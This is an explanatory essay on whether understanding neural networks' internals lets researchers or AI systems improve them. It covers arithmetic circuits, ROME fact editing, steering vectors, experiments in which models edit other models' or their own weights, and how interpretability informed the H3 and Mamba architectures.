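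Better training can remove this waste as well. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the model worked out the next digit and built an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large language models lack this mechanism because their training data never required systematic carrying. Nikankin and colleagues likewise think that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture. They found that their models learned the heuristics early in training and then kept reinforcing them.

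### Circuits that people wrote by hand

Researchers have put a mechanism into a network by choosing the weights themselves. The image model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at various angles. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network builds these detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges. They then wrote a small program that set the weights of an artificial version, which had hundreds of neurons across five layers. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the real ones did over a range of curve sizes and angles.

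This is strong evidence that they understood the circuit, but they had copied it rather than improved it. The artificial neurons only approximated the originals, so putting them into InceptionV1 would probably have made it slightly worse.

AdderBoard, a 2026 contest, compares hand-written and trained networks directly. It began when the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Other people then joined, many working with agents. Contestants may train the weights or write them by hand, but the program that runs the network must not contain any logic specific to addition.

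In a contest to build the smallest network that can add, the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters by April 2026 and the smallest hand-written one had 10. Both got every test sum right. The contest counts a number only once even if the network reuses it, and leaves out fixed schemes for encoding position, so these counts understate the networks' size, but the comparison is still informative. Papailiopoulos explains that hand-written networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to be able to find them.

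Most of the reduction in parameters, however, came without anyone writing weights by hand. Contestants shrank the trained networks by a factor of 98, from 6,080 parameters to 62, by trying different architectures, number formats and training schedules. Writing the weights by hand reduced the count by a further factor of about 6. Some of the trained designs drew on insight into the task. For example, the 62-parameter network places the digits along an arc of a circle, which takes only three parameters.

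These contestants already knew the addition method taught in schools and only had to express it in a transformer, using attention to line up the digits and the feed-forward network to add them and handle the carry. An AI that knew a good algorithm for another task could do the same, but AdderBoard doesn't show that reading a network would reveal a better algorithm than the one the network had already learned.

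Installing such an adder in a large language model would be harder than writing one from scratch. The model would need to recognise when a text calls for addition, including when the numbers appear as words. GPT-5's tokenizer puts digits into tokens in groups of three, so the adder would have to separate them. It would also have to write its answer into the residual stream in a form that later layers can use. An editor who knew how the network represents numbers could design these connections directly, while one who didn't could insert the adder and train the connections around it.

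### Unused depth and tangled representations

Whole layers may also be wasteful. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often disrupted later computations, but skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them and almost none on the processing of later tokens. The second half seemed mainly to refine the prediction for the current token rather than compute intermediate results that the model could build on.

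Csordás and colleagues found that the models did not use more of their depth on harder problems. When a question took four steps of reasoning, there was no sign that the fourth step happened in later layers than the first. They also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one by training simple maps from the layers of one to the layers of the other. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model appeared to spread similar computations over more layers.

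Part of the reason may be how transformers add up their layers' outputs. The running total in the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a later layer needs a larger output to have the same influence. An output of length 1 can turn a total of length 2 by up to 30 degrees, but a total of length 20 by less than 3. A network could compensate with larger weights in its later layers, but weight decay discourages this. Weight decay, which cleaned up the modular addition network, may therefore contribute to waste in a large one.

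Little-used layers still matter, though. The late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which removing half of a model's layers barely changed its score on a test of general knowledge but lowered its performance in mathematics. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also qualifies the finding. Across five model families, it found that some of the larger models settled on plausible answers in earlier layers when the task was easy, and that models used more layers to combine information as chains of reasoning got longer.

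The main remedies so far are new ways of training. A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times instead of having separate weights for each step. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models, and models deepened in stages during training, relied much more on their late layers than ordinary models did. According to *Looped World Models* (2026), the Ouro family of looped language models was two to three times as parameter-efficient as ordinary models. This saves memory rather than computation, since the model still has to run each loop.

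A network might also hold the right information in a badly organised form. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw nearly the same picture, such as a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked best from random variations. The others learned by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture. Changing one weight in a bred network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the skull's mouth, while in a trained network it tended to distort several unrelated parts.

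If large models are tangled in the same way, reorganising them might help a lot. But each of these networks learned only a single picture, which put little pressure on gradient descent to separate the parts. There is much more pressure to do so when a model has to handle millions of different texts. The cleaner networks also came from a kind of search guided by people's taste in pictures, which didn't require anyone to understand a network.

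Even a mechanism that looks fragmented may be sound. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined the curve detectors in InceptionV1, each of which responds to a narrow range of angles. The individual neurons and the features found by a sparse autoencoder both split up a single continuous representation of angle, which a different tool recovered whole. In this case the fragmentation came at least partly from the method of analysis, and merging the fragments in the network might not have improved it.

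### Knowledge that no short program can replace

Addition is unusually easy to compress because a short rule covers a vast number of examples. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and a network with ten parameters can add any of them. Most facts have no such rule. Recording someone's birthday, which is one of about 365 possibilities, takes log₂(365) ≈ 8.5 bits. A million unrelated birthdays take about a megabyte, and no algorithm can store them exactly in much less.

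Much of what a large language model learns is like this, as Sutton's remark about the complexity of minds suggests. This material has partial regularities, such as the tendency of French surnames to go with French first names, and networks already exploit many of them. An editor might find a more compact way to store the facts, or move some to a database outside the network. But the model would have to look up the facts that were moved, and could no longer draw on them freely while processing a text.

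Duplicated mechanisms may be worth keeping too. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. If the two routes sometimes fail on different questions, removing the shortcut would make the model less accurate, and the added accuracy may justify the extra weights.

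One attempt to make networks readable from the start suggests that readable networks are less efficient. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were much smaller and easier to follow than those in ordinary models. But at a given size, sparser models were less capable, and the researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

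Part of that penalty comes from hardware, because graphics processors gain little from scattered zeros. Better chips or software could reduce it, but the result still counts against the idea that the tangle in an ordinary network is mostly an accident that a good engineer could remove without loss. Some of the tangle seems to be how the network fits so much into its weights.

### What a built-in calculator would add

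A model that can already run code would gain much less from the built-in calculator that *AI 2027* describes. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could execute code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. A built-in adder would avoid both errors, but a little more training in using the tool might also avoid them.

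Building in the adder would also save time. A model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations per token, so writing a 30-token request to a calculator takes about 6 trillion operations, while the addition itself takes a few dozen. A circuit inside the network would avoid nearly all of those operations. The overall saving depends on how often the model calculates. If calculator requests make up 1% of the tokens it produces, eliminating them saves about 1% of its computation.

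Exact internal arithmetic would help more when a model needs to calculate in the middle of another task. While reading a company's accounts, for example, it could check every total without first having to notice that a figure looked suspicious and stop to test it. This might improve judgments that depend on many small estimates. No one has shown how large this effect would be, and a developer could try to get some of the same benefit by training the model on problems that require quick mental arithmetic.

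Someone editing a trained network would gain most by improving the operations that an ordinary program can't do instead, but nobody yet has better algorithms for those operations.

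## Whether knowing where a computation happens tells you how to change it

The guidance premise is that understanding a network shows which changes would make it more capable overall. Researchers have spent longer on the simpler task of changing a single fact. If they can find where a language model stores the location of the Space Needle, they should be able to make the model place it in another city.

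### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find facts and ROME (rank-one model editing) to change them. Causal tracing is a form of patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. In a clean run, the researchers record every activation while the model answers "Seattle".
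2. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In a restored run, they add the noise again but put back one activation from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely, that activation carried information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third step for every layer and token. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention at that token. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

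ROME treats such a layer as a store of keys and values. The layer's first matrix turns the subject into a pattern of neuron activations, the key. Its second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, which the layer adds to the residual stream:

value = W × key

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the key k* for "Space Needle" and a new value v*. It gets the key by averaging the neuron activations at the end of the name over 50 short random contexts. It finds the value by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model answers "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the Space Needle is. It then corrects the matrix:

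new W = W + (v* − W k*) × uᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

C describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text. The formula makes uᵀk* equal to 1, so the key k* returns exactly v*. The value for any other key k changes by the same correction multiplied by uᵀk. If uᵀk is 0, the value stays the same, and if it is 0.1, the value shifts by a tenth of the correction. Using C keeps uᵀk small for common keys. The correction has rank one because it can change the layer's output in only one direction.

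In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new, false answer more likely than the true one almost every time, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer, which means training it further on the new fact, changed the fact equally well but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. A theory of how the network stores facts therefore led to a more precise edit, but it only specified where and in what form to make the change. The researchers still needed gradient descent to find the new value.

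### Where a fact is and where to change it

ROME's designers used average causal tracing results to choose one layer to edit for every fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing each fact separately would show where to edit it. The test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts it could state correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that editing methods usually change. Yet editing layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible change on average, and worked very slightly worse for the facts that tracing placed in that layer.

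Hase and colleagues then found that the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures may understate how useful tracing is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

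This may be because the residual stream is a running total, so an editor can change the result by changing almost any of the terms. If five numbers add up to 100 and someone wants 90, they can subtract 10 from any of them, including one that didn't make the total too high. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. Some later users of ROME skip the tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgments, used a default layer.

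This matters for self-improvement because locating a computation is the lowest level of understanding. An AI with a complete map of what its network stores and where might still have to search for the right edit by trying several places and comparing the results. The finding doesn't refute the guidance premise for an AI with mature interpretability, because such an AI could by definition predict what each edit would do. Meng and colleagues also got some useful guidance from tracing, which identified the last token of the subject's name as the place to intervene. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts in models of up to 6 billion weights, and they think it unlikely that interpretability will never improve editing.

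### What an edit does to everything else

If the Space Needle were in Paris, many other facts would be different too, but ROME doesn't change all of them. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an editor has to change both. An edit can also have unintended effects. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which fits the new field but wasn't implied by the edit.

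Small side effects add up when someone makes many edits. Suppose that each edit shifts the value for an unrelated key by 1% of a full correction, in a random direction. Random shifts partly cancel out, so the total grows with the square root of the number of edits:

total shift after 10,000 edits ≈ √10,000 × 1% = 100%

By then, the accidental change is as large as a deliberate edit.

In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim tested a small language model after 10,000 successive updates to its knowledge. When the updates were made by fine-tuning, including a common version called LoRA that trains a small addition to the weights, the model could recall at most 36.3% of the new facts. Its perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) also rose above 1,000, which means it typically gave the correct next word a probability below 1 in 1,000, down from about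 1 in 50 before the updates.

Kim's alternative stores new facts in a separate layer outside the trained network. It answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases, left 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged and barely affected perplexity. The comparison doesn't show how an editor with a detailed understanding of the network would have performed. But it suggests that leaving the existing weights alone may be the safest way to add many facts, and an external store of facts does little to improve a model's reasoning.

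### From facts to abilities

Changing a fact is easier than improving an ability because the editor knows the desired answer. ROME can search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", but nobody can specify the corresponding value for being better at mathematics, since it would have to help with problems whose answers the editor doesn't know.

Knowing what a component does may not even show whether the network needs it. Strengthening an image classifier's dog neuron could make the network worse, even though it seems a reasonable way to improve dog recognition. Class-selective neurons like this one are the leftovers of early training that Biderman and colleagues describe. Researchers could easily understand what these neurons did, but could not infer from that how much they contributed to the network.

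Other researchers are more hopeful about improving a model's abilities by changing its internals. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, argues that progress through larger models, more data and more compute is running into bottlenecks, and that further advances will have to come from understanding internal mechanisms.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. (Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing a layer's bias, a constant the layer adds to its output, so researchers can make this kind of steering permanent.) *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found vectors for several habits of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding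 or subtracting a vector made the models more or less likely to do things such as backtrack or express uncertainty.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to raise performance. They found vectors that made a base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, perform particular reasoning steps. A classifier built from a reasoning model's activations determined when to apply each vector, while the base model wrote all the text. This combination recovered much of the reasoning model's advantage, which suggests that the base model already had many of the necessary mechanisms and that further training mainly taught it when to use them.

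This change inside a model did improve its ability, and it depended on some understanding of how the model reasons. But it also required an already trained reasoning model. The researchers used that model's reasoning to find the vectors and its activations to decide when to use them, so they reproduced an advantage that came from training. An AI trying to surpass every existing model would have no better model to copy.

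The choice of layer seems to matter little for improving reasoning too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained separate steering vectors for individual layers. Vectors at many layers recovered a substantial fraction of the gain from training the whole model. As with facts, an effective place to intervene need not be where the network originally did the computation.

Asking a model to do something can also work better than steering it. AxBench, the public test on which sparse autoencoders did poorly, compares ways of making a model's answers include a chosen concept. In the original comparison, a plain written instruction worked better than every steering method. This agrees with Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, but AxBench measures control over what a model writes about, and a model may not reason better just because someone asks it to.

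### Agents that edit weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT tested in November 2026 whether a coding agent could improve another model by changing its weights directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, and asked it to improve the model's mathematics. Astra could run the model on batches of practice problems up to 50 times, but it could not train it.

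Astra found that the small model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the loops to a direction that the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19 were adding to the residual stream. It then subtracted this direction from some of their weights. The edit changed 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

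Few targeted edits have produced such a large gain, but this one removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical knowledge. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) points out that the model's documentation included a warning about these loops and that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with easier ways to stop them. The control run by Takehi and colleagues supports his reading. Astra had no success with Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops. The model's score started at 6.8% and never rose above 7.7%.

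Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. With 50 runs of the small model, Claude raised its score from 6.7% to 58.1% by a different method. It changed the model's output and left layers 15 and 19 alone. One change made the choice of each token more random, and another adjusted how readily the model wrote "Wait" or the marker that ends its reasoning. The change in randomness alone brought the score to about 21–22%. Raising the temperature, the ordinary setting for randomness, from 0.6 to 1.0 brought the unedited model to 19.6%.

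Astra did not need to find the part responsible for the loops, because changing something else worked at least as well. Hase and colleagues found the same thing at a smaller scale. Claude's edits to Gemma failed.

Kundu also asked Claude to repair small networks that control simulated vehicles. One never got its car up a hill, and another kept its vehicle hovering without landing. Claude's best edits raised their success rates from zero to 100% and 85.6%, respectively. In nine of ten attempts, Claude switched off the trained units and installed a textbook controller that it remembered. The scenario in *AI 2027* includes this kind of replacement, in which explicit code takes over from a learned mechanism. It worked here because a good controller already existed.

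Trial and error helped more when Claude didn't already know a good solution. In one task, it had to write a network that swings a two-jointed pendulum upwards. Scores closer to zero are better. Without testing, Claude's median network scored −283, while a briefly trained network scored −91. When Claude could test its network on five batches of attempts, it found that it had the direction of the force backwards, corrected it and reached −85. Fully trained networks reached −76.

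### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model modify itself directly, though in a limited way. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and activations and let it test changes on practice problems, but blocked all training.

The model had a similar fault to the smaller one. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about 80% of its practice answers were cut off, while 96% of those it finished were correct. In one session it compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers. The layer where the difference was largest was again not the best one to edit. When the model edited layer 56, where the difference was large, its accuracy fell. It then weakened the corresponding direction by 5% in layer 8, where the difference was smaller, and accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2%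 to 58.3%.

A later series of eight sessions did better. The model withdrew its edit in five and kept it in three, and the best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. That edit increased one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer (a type of layer that keeps a running memory of the text), and fewer answers ran out of tokens. Smaller models in the same family did much worse, and the 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

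Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rose over the eight sessions, but the improvements did not build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each successful edit replaced the previous one. The result supports the claim that a model can improve by editing itself, but not yet the claim that each improvement makes the next one easier.

A separate test shows that a model can locate a fault correctly and still make the wrong changes. Fan and colleagues filled a small block of weights in layer 30 with noise, which reduced accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The model examined the damaged copy and correctly identified the matrix, whose largest weight was 1,397 times its typical one. It then limited the extreme weights in that matrix, but also in 19 undamaged ones. Together these changes restored accuracy to 33%, while the change to the damaged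 matrix alone restored it to 55%.

### How much of this is understanding

An agent that proposes an edit, tests it and keeps it if the score rises is searching, even if it explains each step. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. The agents do use their knowledge of networks to choose what to try, which is probably why a few dozen tests can be enough even though random changes to billions of weights would almost never help.

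But other methods can achieve similar results. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Salloum and Ali used Astra's published logs to design a conventional optimisation method that improved the small Qwen model more than Astra had, in fewer runs. Their method did benefit from Astra's discoveries. *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) reports no case where a language model learned something from trained weights that a simple statistic missed. When the language model could measure and revise its edits, they matched a fit by gradient descent.

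Takehi and colleagues expect language models to soon optimise neural network weights directly. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, disagrees. He thinks a competent human researcher would have fixed the looping model in much the same way as Astra, and compares editing weights to altering a compiled program. Programmers can do this, but they get better results by changing the source code and recompiling, and the equivalent for a neural network is to train it differently.

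*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. The best agents could read small networks and write simple controllers without running them. They could not yet reliably repair language models, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An AI improving itself would often need to tell these apart, or it could spend most of its effort on impossible edits.

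## From induction heads to alternatives to the transformer

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Later that year, a group based mainly at Stanford drew on that work to design H3, a layer that could replace most of the attention in a language model. H3 became the most cited case of interpretability making AI more capable, and several released models now contain related layers. The case is also a good test of the guidance premise, because later researchers checked how these layers work.

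### Why long texts are expensive for attention

For each token, an attention head computes a score for that token and every earlier one. For a text of N tokens, each head therefore computes

number of scores = N × (N + 1) / 2

A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million scores, and one of 10,000 requires about 50 million. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of scores but only doubles the work of the feed-forward layers. Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra (2024) point out in *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* that when the model generates text, each token also takes more memory and computation than the last, because the model has to store vectors for all the earlier tokens and read them for each new one.

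A state space model avoids both costs by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state. At each token it updates the state and computes an output from it:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

output = C × new state + D × current token

The model learns A, B, C and D during training. If the state were a single number and A were 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 0.5% after 50 more tokens. Real models keep many numbers that fade at different rates. Because the state stays the same size, writing the ten-thousandth token takes no more work than writing the tenth. Training is also efficient. In the early models, A was the same at every step, so each output was a fixed weighted sum of past inputs (a convolution). A standard method can compute all these sums for N tokens in roughly N × log N steps.

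The drawback is that the state has to compress all the earlier tokens, while attention can look up any one of them and copy it exactly.

### How H3 was designed

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models predicted text worse than transformers. The paper on induction heads had argued that a few simple copying skills account for most of a transformer's in-context learning, so Fu and Dao's team tested small models on two such skills. The first task was to recall which token had followed a special marker. The second, associative recall, was to read a list of pairs and complete one of them. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

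Attention scored 100% on both tasks. A state space model called S4D scored 36% on the first and 86% on the second. Gated State Spaces, a model designed for language, scored 7% and 78%. Guessing would have scored 5% and 25%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens across the text.

They added a component for each. One is a shift, a small memory that holds the last few tokens and moves them along by one place at each step. The other is multiplication between the outputs of the memories and the current token, which the model can use to compare them. Like attention, H3 computes three vectors, Q, K and V, from each token, and then combines them:

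output = Q × long memory(shift(K) × V)

In the example above, when the model reaches "2", the shift still holds "a". Multiplying them stores "2" in the long memory because "a" came just before it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves "2". The two heads of an induction circuit divide the work in a similar way. H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tasks.

It also predicted ordinary text much better than earlier state space models. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million weights on web text and measured their perplexity, for which lower is better. The transformer scored 20.6. They also trained versions that kept two attention layers out of twelve:

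| | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Gated State Spaces** | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| **H3** | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed nearly nine-tenths of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. With two attention layers, H3 and Gated State Spaces both beat the transformer, but H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. The attention layers gave Gated State Spaces most of what Fu and colleagues had designed H3 to provide, and earlier work on Gated State Spaces had already tried combining them with attention.

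The hybrid version of H3 still performed well in models of up to 2.7 billion weights. At that size, its perplexity on a standard collection of texts was 5.4, against 5.7 for a comparable transformer (lower is better). At 1.3 billion weights, it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. To train H3 efficiently, Fu and colleagues also had to write new software for graphics processors, and that work was unrelated to induction heads.

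### Harder tests of recall

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) also based their toy tasks on interpretability research, but made them harder with longer texts and larger vocabularies. Their design, Hyena, alternates multiplication with convolutions as long as the whole text, and uses a small neural network to generate the convolution weights. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2%, compared with 0.6% for H3. In language models of 355 million weights, Hyena nearly matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) with about 20% less training computation.

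Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang found in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* that recall was still a problem, although these results had suggested otherwise. They trained 17 language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, and compared transformers with H3, Hyena and similar designs. They measured recall in ordinary text by how well the models predicted tokens that complete a repeated pair, such as the second "Bergey" in a text that mentions "Maison Bergey" twice. Poor predictions of these tokens explained more than 82% of the gap in perplexity between the transformers and the other models. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

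Yet all of the newer designs passed the usual toy test of associative recall. Eyuboglu and colleagues traced the contradiction to the test, which used a tiny vocabulary and required recalling only one pair, always at the same place in the text. Predicting real text often requires several recalls at unpredictable places. When they changed the test to reflect this, H3 and Hyena could still solve it, but they needed longer vectors for longer texts, while a transformer did not.

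A convolution moves information by the same distance everywhere in a text. If "A" last appeared two tokens ago and "C" last appeared six tokens ago, the model needs a shift of two for "A" and a shift of six for "C". It can handle every possible distance only by applying many shifts at once, which takes longer vectors. Attention determines the right distance from the tokens themselves.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding attention to three layers of a simple convolutional model, but only where a token had occurred earlier in the text. This lowered its perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, close to a transformer's 9.44. When they spread the same amount of attention over random places, perplexity rose to 12.94. They had found the fault by sorting a model's errors into types, without examining its activations, and they used the explanation to decide where to add attention.

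Later designs let the current token affect how the model uses its memory. The same research group's Based combines short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that adds up information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, A and B change with each token, so the model can decide what to keep:

new state = A(current token) × old state + B(current token) × current token

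Neither Mamba nor Based matched attention on recall. Arora, Eyuboglu and Rudra report results for models with 1.3 billion weights on tasks such as extracting information from a document. Mamba scored 42% below a transformer on documents of 1,000 tokens and 55% below on documents of 2,000. Based scored 27% and 41% below.

### How much credit interpretability deserves

H3 caused some alarm among AI safety researchers. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called it a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Its writer expected H3 and Hyena to have little effect on the speed of AI progress, and doubted that this kind of architecture would become the state of the art. But they took the papers as evidence that better understanding can lead to more capable systems, and called this a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability work. They were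 unsure whether publishing was worth the risk, since it also drives scientific progress and interpretability is probably crucial for making AI safe. One commenter replied that exploratory research helps capabilities more than safety because capabilities are easier to improve, and recommended studying models' values instead. Another answered that targeted research would miss problems nobody had thought to look for.

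Lawrence Chan, who had doubted that any advance credited to interpretability would last at scale, became less sure after Mamba appeared. In 2024 he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability can make AI more capable. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long used toy tasks to study what models can do. Researchers were indeed testing neural networks on associative recall by 2014, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for their version of the task. The work on induction heads added a reason to think that this old test mattered for language.

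Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, examined whether the new designs recall information the way their designers intended. They trained small models on associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The highest probability each design gave the right answer was 100% for attention, 99% for Based, 90% for Mamba, 30% for Hyena and below 2% for H3. The shift and multiplication that let H3 pass the original test, which had a vocabulary of ten, were not enough for this one.

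They then used patching to see how the successful models did the task. They changed the relevant key, such as "C" in the pair "C 3", which made the model fail, and then restored the original activation at one position. If restoring it at "3" brought back the right answer, the model must have recorded at "3" that "C" came before it, as an induction circuit does. Attention and Based worked this way, but Mamba seemed to do the whole task at the final token, in a single layer.

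Mamba's layers also contain a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it and is much simpler than the state space component. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues reduced the convolution's width to one token, Mamba no longer learned the task, but a width of two was enough to restore its performance. Further patching showed that the convolution links each key to its value, usually by carrying the information to the start of the next pair. The state space component then retrieves that information, so the task depends on both operations.

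The result depends on the task, though. In a second test, related tokens could be some distance apart, as they often are in real sentences. Mamba learned this task even without its convolutions, by using two layers much as a transformer does.

The finding about convolutions strengthens the case for crediting interpretability, because the study of induction heads may have contributed a working component as well as a test. H3's shift is a kind of short convolution, and Dao helped design both H3 and Mamba. Arora, Rathi and colleagues add that the original paper on induction heads showed that a single attention layer can learn induction if it also has a convolution two tokens long. This evidence is circumstantial, since a designer could also have tried short convolutions because they are common and take little compute.

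Researchers have also used the toy tasks to search for better architectures. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) assembled six kinds of task, including recall, copying and compression, that take only minutes of training. They used the scores to choose promising designs, then trained more than 500 language models with up to 7 billion weights to check the choices. Designs with higher scores tended to have lower perplexity at scale, and the best new hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing designs for the same computation. This fits the view that understanding guides search, since the researchers based the tests on ideas about what models need to do, used them to narrow the options, and then trained models to determine which designs were better.

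### Hybrid models in 2026

The designs that spread were hybrids, which use linear attention or state space layers in most of the network and ordinary attention in the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0-H among released hybrids. Qwen3.5 has one ordinary attention layer for every three linear ones. The Granite models that Zeng and colleagues studied have four ordinary attention layers out of 40. The forum post's prediction was therefore partly wrong, at least for open models. Laboratories publish little about the design of their best closed models, though Anthropic describes all current frontier models as transformers.

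Developers seem to have chosen these proportions mainly by trial and error. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 72 trained models with six kinds of linear layer and several proportions of ordinary attention. General language ability hardly changed with the proportion, but recall improved as the share of ordinary attention rose. The paper recommends between three and six linear layers for each ordinary one. The linear designs that worked best alone did not always make the best hybrids, which would have been hard to predict by studying each part separately.

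A finding about retrieval did change a design, though only in small research models. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (February 2026), Bick, Xing and Gu started with Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer with 512 attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the ten most important heads, replaced the others with state space components, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. On tasks that depend heavily on retrieval, the hybrid reached 95% of the original's average score, compared with 49% for a version with no attention heads. Earlier conversions needed to keep at least a quarter of the heads to do as well.

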